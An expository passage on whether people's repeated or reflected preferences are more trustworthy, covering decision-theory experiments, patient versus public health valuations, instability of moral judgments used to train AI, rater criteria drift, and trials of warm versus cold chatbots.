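In other experiments, researchers point out a conflict between someone's choices and a principle, rather than leaving the person to find it through practice. The person then decides what to do about it. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this with business executives. They made some choices, read arguments for and against several principles of decision theory, and discussed them with him for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have unintentionally persuaded the executives to follow the principles.

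In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) designed an experiment with less room for persuasion. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

1. Participants looked at simple rules and decided whether each rule should make a choice for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. One rule was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A when only A and B are available.
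2. They made 33 choices among lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

A decision from any stage could determine how much money participants earned. Participants selected the six main rules about 85% of the time, but those who selected a rule later broke it about as often as those who had not selected it. Of the 468 conflicts that followed, participants resolved 47% by changing their lottery choices and 13% by dropping the rule, and left 37% unresolved.

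Some participants may have changed their choices just because a rule on a screen looked official. To check this, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. Under one of these, for example, if you pick A from all three options, you pick B when only A and B are available. Participants selected these absurd rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices conflicted with one, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices in only 20%, so they were not obeying every rule they saw.

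The check gave a less reassuring result for the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer a day at the beach to a day at a museum, you should also prefer a coin flip between the beach and staying home to a coin flip between the museum and staying home. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online study of the axiom with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit it in 31% of cases. The rate was the same when their choices conflicted with the opposite of independence, so these revisions are no evidence that people recognized a mistake.

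Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data. The original analysis treated each conflict as a separate piece of evidence, although one person could supply many of them. After correcting for this, they found that participants were clearly more willing to obey the sensible rule than its opposite for only two of the six rules: the rule about A, B and C, and transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. For some of the other rules, there was little evidence either way because hardly anyone had selected the opposite rule.

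They then repeated the experiment online with 451 new participants, using only the rule about A, B and C. On average, participants who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for violations of the opposite rule. The difference was real but much smaller than in the laboratory study.

The rule about A, B and C is relevant to richer options because someone who breaks it has reversed her ranking of A and B merely because C was available. Some people regard this as an error once they see it. In these experiments, C was a lottery with stated odds, so it gave no new information about A or B. Tasting a third wine can be different, because you may learn to notice a flaw in the first. The experiments give a reason to distrust reversals when there is nothing to learn from the new option.

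### Second thoughts about retirement

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers described the same plans in several ways. When they presented two plans as two-stage gambles, 25% of students picked the first plan, compared with 43% when they combined the stages into overall probabilities.

The researchers then showed students pairs of their own choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students revised inconsistent choices to be consistent 46% of the time. When asked about choices that were already consistent, they changed them only 2% of the time, so being asked to reconsider was rarely enough on its own to change their minds.

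Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, the share of possible inconsistencies in their choices fell from 22% to 8%, although some of the improvement from the first session had worn off by the start of the second. One kind of inconsistency did not decline: some students chose differently at a late stage of a plan depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option. This happened in about 14% of possible cases at both the beginning and the end, which suggests that some of them saw nothing wrong with it.

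A student could become consistent just by making the same arbitrary choice every time. If so, her final choices would match between the first and second sessions no more often than her initial ones. Initial choices matched 68% of the time and final choices 72%, which suggests that reflection brought students slightly closer to a stable preference.

The researchers also estimated that the variance of the students' errors fell by about 70%. In the model of the two reports, this would reduce an error variance of 4 to 1.2 and give the later report more than three times the weight of the earlier one. But they assumed that every departure from a particular version of expected utility theory is an error, so if a student sincerely rejects the theory, her considered opinion is counted as an error too.

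When students explained why they had revised their choices, about 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, which supports trusting the later choice. About 38% of the time they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that students had come to understand their preferences better, but the questions could equally have given them new ones.

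The students were about 21 on average and were imagining life after 65. Reflection could help them see that two descriptions referred to the same plan, but it couldn't teach them what it is like to live on a small pension. None of them was an experienced judge in Mill's sense, so their revised choices are better evidence of what they thought about risk than of what would be good for them in old age.

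Thinking harder can also make a judgment worse. In their review, the same researchers describe studies in which people who wrote down reasons before choosing were less affected by how a problem was worded. But they add that giving reasons is known to impair some kinds of judgment, including decisions that depend on feelings. Writing down reasons may therefore help someone compare pensions but make it harder for her to choose a painting to live with.

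### When choosing changes the preference

In all these experiments, people made choices before researchers measured their preferences again, and choosing may change what they prefer. Lee and Holyoak (2024) call this choice-induced preference change. Psychologists have studied it since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. In this paradigm, a person rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. The gap between her ratings of the two items usually grows in favor of the one she chose.

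The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about what they gave up, and relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options can grow even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about a preference that the first ratings missed.

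Suppose a woman gives two posters the same rating, although she really likes one of them 1 point more. When she chooses between them, she picks the one she likes better 80% of the time. If her second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen poster will score 1 point higher than the rejected one in 80% of cases and 1 point lower in the other 20%, for an average lead of 0.6 points. Because the first ratings showed no gap, choosing the poster seems to have made her like it more, even though her liking never changed.

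Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-induced preference change in the free-choice paradigm*, produced the same false effect in computer simulations in which true preferences never changed. Chen and Risen had offered a proof that the gap must grow whenever preferences are stable. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that this proof was incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be recovered. The poster example depends only on the weaker claim that the gap can grow, which is enough to make the original design unreliable.

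Researchers can remove the artifact by adding a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. This group's choices also reveal preferences that the first ratings missed, but they cannot have influenced either set of ratings because they came after both. Any extra gap in the group that chose after the first rating and before the second must come from the choice itself. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined the results of studies designed to avoid the artifact and concluded that the effect is real.

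Another way to avoid the problem is to mislead people about what they chose. In a study by Johansson and colleagues (2013), participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, so participants believed they had picked the face they had rejected. When they later saw the pairs again, they chose the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. A hidden preference for these faces cannot explain the change, because the participants had first chosen against them.

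These participants had learned nothing new about the faces and had only been misled about their own choice, so their later preference deserves no extra trust. The effect also makes repeated judgments less informative. If a rater picks the long answer ten times in a row, her early choices may have made the later ones more likely. Averaging the ten verdicts as if their errors were independent would then overstate the certainty of the estimate.

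## People who have lived in both conditions

Public agencies that pay for health care have to decide whose preferences to trust. To compare a drug that relieves pain with one that prolongs life, they need a number for how good or bad it is to live with each condition. They take that number from people's preferences, and people who have a condition often rank it differently from people who have only heard about it.

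### Trading years for health

One common way to value a health condition is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years with a condition, such as blindness, and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at eight years, the condition gets a value of 8/10, or 0.8. Full health has a value of 1 and death 0. Multiplying the value by the number of years gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so ten years at 0.8 count as eight QALYs.

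Suppose patients rate life with a condition at 0.8 and the general public rates it at 0.6. Curing someone for ten years then adds 2 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 4 by the public's. A treatment that adds ten years of life without curing the condition adds 8 QALYs by the patients' ratings and 6 by the public's. An agency that switched from the public's ratings to the patients' would therefore place less value on curing the condition and more on extending the lives of people who have it.

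### How far patients and the public differ

Patients usually value their own health more highly than the public values the same state. *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* (Wilson, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) calls this "a near-universal finding". The size of the gap varies a lot. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that had asked both patients and people without the condition to value health states. In time trade-offs, patients' values were higher by 0.05 on average. The gap was 0.02 when both groups valued the same written description and 0.24 when patients valued their own health, though the 0.24 figure comes from only three of the 25 estimates. There was no significant gap in the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

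An earlier review, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no reliable gap even when patients valued their own health. Peeters suggests that newer studies may explain part of the disagreement and that the earlier review may have counted some groups more than once.

How much patients and the public disagree also depends on the severity of the condition. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports time trade-offs by about 200 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and 221 members of the public. Both groups read the same descriptions. For the most severe state, the patients' average was 0.69 and the public's was 0.59. For the mildest, the averages were 0.87 and 0.88, so the two groups disagreed only about the states that are hardest to imagine without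 having the disease.

The gap between patients' and non-patients' ratings can also reverse. In *A reversal in the public/patient discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected healthy people to underestimate how bad conditions with no outward sign are. They found that pain patients gave pain a lower value than non-patients did, so patients don't always think well of the condition they have.

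### Why they differ

The simplest explanation is that patients know things the public doesn't. A written description leaves a lot out, and healthy people may misjudge what matters. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus experience*, observes that energy is extremely important to how people assess their own well-being, but the public gives it much less weight when valuing health states. He thinks that when healthy people put a value on being blind, they are mainly reporting how much they fear it.

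The public may also focus only on what an illness takes away. Someone who imagines going blind tends to picture the terrible first weeks and overlook the conversations, meals and music that would stay much the same.

Healthy people also underestimate how well they would adapt. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people spent a week carrying devices that beeped at random times and asked about their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. In another study, people thought about good and bad events from their past and whether their feelings had lasted as they expected. Afterward they rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg higher.

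But when the researchers randomly assigned people to do this exercise before a time trade-off or standard gamble, it did not significantly change the values they gave any of four conditions. People who had learned that they would probably be fairly happy were still willing to give up as much to stay healthy. Colostomy patients, whose bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen into a bag, also placed a high value on health, even though they reported moods similar to other people's. When asked to imagine having 120 months to live, they would give up a median of 18 to have normal bowel function, which implies a value of 0.85 for life with a colostomy. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about what they are able to do as well as how they feel. A time trade-off can capture both, while a mood diary captures only feelings.

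People can adapt to a condition by learning about it or by changing their tastes. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, quote the example of a paraplegic former cyclist who takes up wheelchair aerobics. She has learned that she can still get the exercise she wanted, and healthy people may not know this. Another patient may feel better only because he has stopped hoping for much, like Elster's fox. Both would report a higher quality of life, but only the cyclist has corrected a mistake about the condition.

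Finally, patients and healthy people may use the rating scale differently. A patient who has been through much worse might rate her life 70 out of 100 when a healthy person would rate the same life 50. Loewenstein and Ubel tested this by asking people with diabetes or emphysema, along with healthy people, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients didn't rate these higher, as they should have if they were using the scale more generously, and they ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did. The researchers also tested whether patients overstate their satisfaction to their doctors. People with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether the caller claimed to be from their clinic or from a university surveying local residents.

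These checks make it hard to dismiss patients' ratings as a quirk of language, though they apply only to ratings, not to time trade-offs. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, still suspect that measurement methods cause most of the gap.

### Whose values an agency should use

Helgesson and colleagues collected arguments for patients' values and for the public's values from 82 articles. Supporters of patients' values argue that healthy people are too far removed from illness to judge it well. To a healthy person, paralysis on one side of the body may seem about as bad with the loss of speech as without it, but being able to speak makes an enormous difference to a patient. Supporters of the public's values reply that patients who have been ill for years may no longer remember what full health is like.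 They also compare patients who have adapted to illness to a happy slave, whose contentment doesn't show that slavery is good for him. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on contentment, but it doesn't show that healthy people judge illness correctly.

Other arguments for using the public's values are about fairness. Taxpayers fund the care, so perhaps they should decide what it is worth. Public health care is also a kind of insurance, which people would ideally choose before knowing what illness they will get. Helgesson and colleagues answer the taxpayer argument by separating who should set priorities from who knows most about a condition. For example, a voter can want a say in the health budget and still want patients to tell her what blindness is like.

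Patients might also skew their answers to get their own treatment funded. Helgesson and colleagues consider this unlikely, since patients tend to give their conditions higher values than the public does, which makes a cure look less worthwhile. This reply works less well for treatments that prolong life, because a high value makes those look more worthwhile, as the QALY example showed.

The reviewers tentatively conclude that patients are the more accurate source because they are better informed. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, nevertheless uses the public's values. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which covers areas such as pain and anxiety, and a table known as a value set converts their answers into a number representing the value of that health state. NICE's *Better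 data for better decisions* explains that the table is based on the general public's judgements of different health states.

NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it will adopt a new table, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) from the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) describes the time trade-off interviews behind the table, which were held with a representative sample of the UK public. NICE wanted to replace preferences from the 1990s because the population, health care and probably people's priorities have changed since then, and because methods have improved. Most of this is an argument for representing the people who live in the country now, which doesn't require them to be better judges of illness than their parents were.

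In an analysis that NICE cites, the cost per QALY of medicines that don't lengthen life rose by an average of 59% under the new values.

Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV), by contrast, preferred values from people who are in the condition, according to guidance that Helgesson and colleagues quote. New TLV guidelines came into force on 1 October 2026, but Quantify Research's *TLV update* (2026) describes them as mainly consolidating existing practice and lists no change to whose values count.

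### Former colostomy patients

If patients' values are better because patients know the condition, people who have recovered from it should give much the same values as people who still have it. Researchers can test this with colostomies, because surgeons can sometimes reconnect the bowel and close the opening.

Smith, Ubel and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients by mail, including 100 whose normal bowel function surgeons had restored, and 567 members of the public over the internet. All three groups valued life with a colostomy in a time trade-off. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, and a similar value to the public, most of whom had presumably never lived with a colostomy.

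Kahneman said in a lecture that the loss of value was twice as large among former patients as among current ones. If current patients would give up 18 months out of 120, for example, former patients would give up 36, which means a value of 0.70 instead of 0.85. Yet the three groups' reports of their present mood differed little, if at all. Current patients were coping reasonably cheerfully with a condition that former patients remembered as terrible.

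Former and current patients both come close to being Mill's experienced judges, since the former patients have known both conditions directly and most current patients lived with a normal bowel before their operation. Yet the two groups disagree, and the inexperienced public agrees with one of them. Mill's test can't settle the matter, because the difference between the groups is the condition they are in when they answer.

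*Misremembering colostomies?* suggests that former patients may have misremembered their experience and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives. If so, their agreement with the public is weak evidence that a colostomy is as bad as both groups think, because the public may be relying on the same theory.

Other patients do sometimes remember illness as worse than it was. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compares the ratings about 120 women gave at the start of a trial with their later recollections, which were significantly worse on seven of ten scales. For example, the women's average rating of their ability to carry on with work and everyday activities was 72 out of 100 at the time, but 41 when they recalled it later. But in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*,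 hip and knee replacement patients recalled their health before surgery as only slightly worse than they had reported, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Kahneman offers an explanation for why former and current patients could value life with a colostomy differently even if they remembered exactly the same facts. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current state, and losses usually weigh more. A former patient with a healthy bowel sees a colostomy as the loss of normal function. A current patient sees normal function as a gain, for which she would have to give up months of life.

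Current patients may also be wrong about life without a colostomy. Kahneman reports that they remembered being much happier before the operation than they probably were, judging by the moods of healthy people. That mistake would make them willing to give up too many months for a cure. So both groups seem to have exaggerated how much a colostomy affects happiness, and even the current patients' 0.85 may be too low as a measure of that effect.

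A third possibility is that the former patients correctly remember having a worse time. They all had reversible colostomies, which surgeons later reversed, and Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Happily Hopeless* that people adapt less well to reversible colostomies than to permanent ones. The study followed 71 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, 41 with a reversible opening and 30 with a permanent one. Patients rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best.

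| Type of opening | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The groups had similar trouble with symptoms, so the researchers think that hoping for a reversal may have kept people from getting used to their situation. Only 33 patients gave ratings at both the beginning and the end, and patients with permanent openings were more likely to have had cancer, but Smith and colleagues got the same pattern after adjusting for the cause of the operation. Their result also means that people can learn different things from six months in the same condition, because what they expect to happen next affects how they live with it.

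*Misremembering colostomies?* cannot rule out this possibility because it compared different people at one time. To rule it out, researchers would need to record patients' moods and time trade-offs while they had a reversible colostomy, then ask the same people again after the reversal. If patients valued life with a colostomy less after the reversal, although the earlier records showed a tolerable life, the likely cause would be memory or the change of viewpoint. If the earlier records already showed misery and a low value, the former patients would be right about their past.

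## What happens when the same people are asked again

Several research teams have asked the same people identical questions more than once to see how stable the judgments used to train AI are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would add, how much they used to drink, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each of the five sessions had 60 such choices and took about 22 minutes, with roughly two days between sessions. The main analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

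Six cases appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' left and right positions to make the repeats harder to recognize.

Response instability is the share of times a person departs from the answer she gives most often to the same case. If she picks Patient A eight times out of ten, her instability is 20%. The average ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the case. Someone who answered by flipping a coin ten times would score about 38%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance, so people were about half as inconsistent as a coin on the least stable cases. If a rater departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of her answers will disagree 32% of the time, and a developer can't detect this by collecting only one answer.

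People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. To measure how difficult each repeated case was for a person, the researchers estimated from her answers to the other cases how much weight she gave each fact, then used those weights to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the more often she switched. People who relied on more facts or took longer to answer also switched more.

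Keswani and colleagues take these patterns to mean that the instability is more than random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't show this, because under the Bradley-Terry model, choices between closely scored options should flip more often even if nobody's scores change.

### Slips, haste and indifference

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers. They held up to ten sessions over two weeks and analyzed the answers of 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time on average. Only five of the 52 people in the second experiment gave the same answer every time on all six repeated cases.

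Careless clicking probably explains little of this. In the second experiment, people had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change one less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1, in one controversial case). The number of facts didn't seem to overwhelm them either. In one easy case the patients differed on all five facts, as they did in the controversial cases, and people's answers were still 99% stable. Closeness was the best predictor of switching, although Boerstler and colleagues note that they have no causal evidence.

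They also suggest that some people may be indifferent. A woman who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Wednesday without changing her view. A developer who treats her second answer as a correction is reading too much into it.

Hard cases also matter more to a developer than easy ones. If one patient would gain twenty years and the other none, a person's choice reveals little about how she weighs years of life against dependent children. Only hard cases can show the point at which one outweighs the other for her, and her answers to those cases are the least reliable.

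The same difficulty arises with AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result fits the kidney studies. Dropping the close calls gives cleaner data but leaves out the small differences between good answers.

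### Changes in how people decide

A person might answer the six repeated cases consistently while changing how she decides the others. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, which estimated how much each fact counted. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between them beyond what chance would produce,

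$$\frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Model instability means that this number is low.

With only sixty answers, two such models would disagree somewhat even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by inventing a decision-maker who always applied the same rules, such as favoring the patient who had waited longer and using other facts only to break ties.

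| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Different sessions of the invented decision-maker | 88–89% |
| Different sessions of the same real person | 80–81% |
| Different real people | 73–75% |

They concluded that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the invented decision-maker never made a random error, and a real person with fixed values who sometimes made such errors would also score below 88%. The small gap between the last two rows understates how consistent people are between sessions, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions and so were more precise than the single-session models.

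Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas noise alone would lower agreement equally at any distance. The correlation was only −0.12, so the change was slight on average, but some people changed much more than others. The researchers split participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups.

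| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Started with few facts and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Started with more facts and also came to rely on fewer |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Kept using many facts but changed how much each one counted |

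These differences affected how well AI could predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a small neural network on some of one person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with unstable answers and models than for the group with stable ones. When they trained a single language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers, the gap shrank to 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

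In another test, they trained networks on answers from one session and checked them against answers from later sessions. For the least stable group, errors grew with time in three of four cases. Noise in the answers would make these people hard to predict from the start, but it wouldn't make the predictions worse over time. Their earlier answers were going out of date, but this doesn't show whether the newer ones were better.

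### Tired or settled

The people who came to rely on fewer facts are the hardest cases. Suppose a woman starts by weighing years of life gained, dependent children and time on the waiting list, but by the fifth session considers only years of life gained. She may have grown bored and stopped reading the other facts, in which case her first session shows what she thinks when she considers everything, and a developer should ignore the later change. Or she may have found, after more than 200 decisions, that the extra years matter most to her, in which case the developer should use her last session because it reflects her considered view.

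She would make the same choices whether she was bored or her view had settled. Averaging the sessions doesn't help, because it would give children less weight than she wants if she was bored and more if her view had settled.

The timing is slight evidence against ordinary tiredness, which should have worn off in the two days between sessions, though boredom with the task could have lasted. But some evidence points the other way. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each fact had influenced them. Members of the two groups with stable answers tended to credit more facts than their choices reflected, as they might if they still believed children mattered but had stopped looking at that line. However, the difference between groups was barely significant for these scores and not significant for people's rankings or written explanations. People may also list facts they think they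 ought to care about.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle the matter and that researchers need to collect people's reasons. They asked participants to describe their strategy only once, at the end, so the replies don't show why anyone's approach changed.

If a developer tries to avoid the problem by keeping only the most consistent raters, the selection will favor people who ignore most of the information, whether or not they are right to ignore it. The people who simplified were in the groups with stable answers. Someone who looks only at years of life gained, for example, will answer a repeated case the same way every time, provided the two patients differ on that measure.

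The answers of people who kept using many facts are also hard to interpret. If they hadn't yet formed a view, the developer should keep asking until they do. If they were considering each case afresh because a life was at stake, their current answers may be as good as any, and Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out the inconsistencies to them.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

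Some answers may not express a preference. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this study in *Position*, where they argue that developers should establish whether raters' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

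In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same reply from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive at different times.

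The researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common such swings are. PRISM participants also saw replies from several models side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored well next to a clumsy one and badly next to a warmer one.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. They drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. Removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the panel stricter.

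This doesn't show that the stricter verdicts were better. The test measured how widely a person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random groups of requests, not whether people gave the same answer twice. By this measure, someone who rates a request to find an old classmate's address at 10 and a request to track a former partner's phone at 95 looks less consistent than someone who rates both at 90, even though the distinction is sensible. The researchers leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

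More direct evidence comes from pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent but worded differently. On three such pairs, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. If wording can change a rating that much, a later rating deserves no more trust than an earlier one.

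### Standards that move with what people see

The patients in the kidney studies got no better or worse from one session to the next. People who rate AI often watch the system improve, which may change what they expect of it. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined recordings of 50 people who had watched AI agents learn three simple games and scored the agents' behavior continuously for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and penalize the same behavior later, once they expect it to head for the goal.

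Ji and Chen's plots show that people gave very different scores to nearly identical clips from different moments. This is weak evidence of shifting standards, because a distracted viewer could produce the same pattern. A change to the training method gives somewhat better evidence. Ji and Chen turned the scores into preferences by comparing only clips from the same five-second window, and agents did worse without this restriction. This would make sense if scores are comparable only over short periods, which could result from shifting standards or from slow changes in attention or mood.

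Even if Ji and Chen are right, the viewer may have wanted the agent to find the treasure all along. Wandering around the map is promising for a beginner but disappointing after nine minutes of practice. Both scores can be correct for the moment she gave them, and they seem to contradict each other because the reward model receives the clip without the time she scored it.

People's standards can also rise without changing which of two answers they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one or call both bad. They included only models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters' comparisons between models held steady over that time, even though their absolute judgments of quality drifted.

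The group of voters may have changed, so this doesn't prove that individuals became pickier. But the result fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the gaps between scores matter. For the loan rater to switch from X to Y, she must have come to care more about something that Y has and X lacks, or to notice it more. Expecting more of every answer would not be enough to make her switch.

Absolute scores need more care, because a system can seem to have improved or declined when only its judges' standards have changed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves and used control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had shifted.

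Sometimes people change what they are looking for as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs. Most of them graded how it picked out names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed those criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. This looks like learning, and it is a good reason to regrade the earlier outputs, as several participants did.

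People also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. They may have realized that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model could do, much as Elster's fox adjusted his opinion of the grapes. The answer would depend on what the list was for, since a stray word might do no harm in a rough summary of topics but ruin a database of company names.

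One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A researcher measuring response instability would have counted those answers as stable and missed the change of mind.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because the criteria depended partly on which outputs each person saw. Their study comes closest of these to showing that exposure changes judgment, but it involved nine people for about an hour each and had no comparison group.

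None of these researchers randomly assigned people to see richer or poorer options. Keswani and colleagues drew the non-repeated patients from the same ranges in every session, and everyone in Ji and Chen's recordings watched an agent that was still learning. A useful comparison group would have watched an agent that never learned to do more than wander. If those viewers also stopped rewarding exploration after several minutes, the cause would be impatience rather than seeing something better.

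## Randomised trials of exposure to AI systems

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbot models, often for weeks. The models mostly differ in how they treat the user, so the trials provide little evidence about exposure to better answers. They can still show how a few weeks of use affects preferences.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to or subtracted from its internal activity. At the warm (relationship-seeking) settings, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and tried to build a bond with the user. At the cold (relationship-avoiding)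 settings, it was formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings for the whole month. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

### A shrinking lead

After every conversation, people rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first conversation, they rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding models more engaging over time.

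Mere exposure alone can't explain this, because it should have moved both sets of ratings in the same direction. People may have learned that the warm model's apparent interest in them was shallow. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the month, and faster with relationship-seeking models. But people can also tire of a style of joking without learning anything, and their ratings would look the same.

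Users rated relationship-seeking models no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones, and this did not change over the month. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy discussions, or about 5 points by the end.

People rated the moderately relationship-seeking model as the most engaging and liked the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the setting people found most engaging.

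### Liking less and still wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with relationship-seeking models scored 6 points higher on this measure of wanting.

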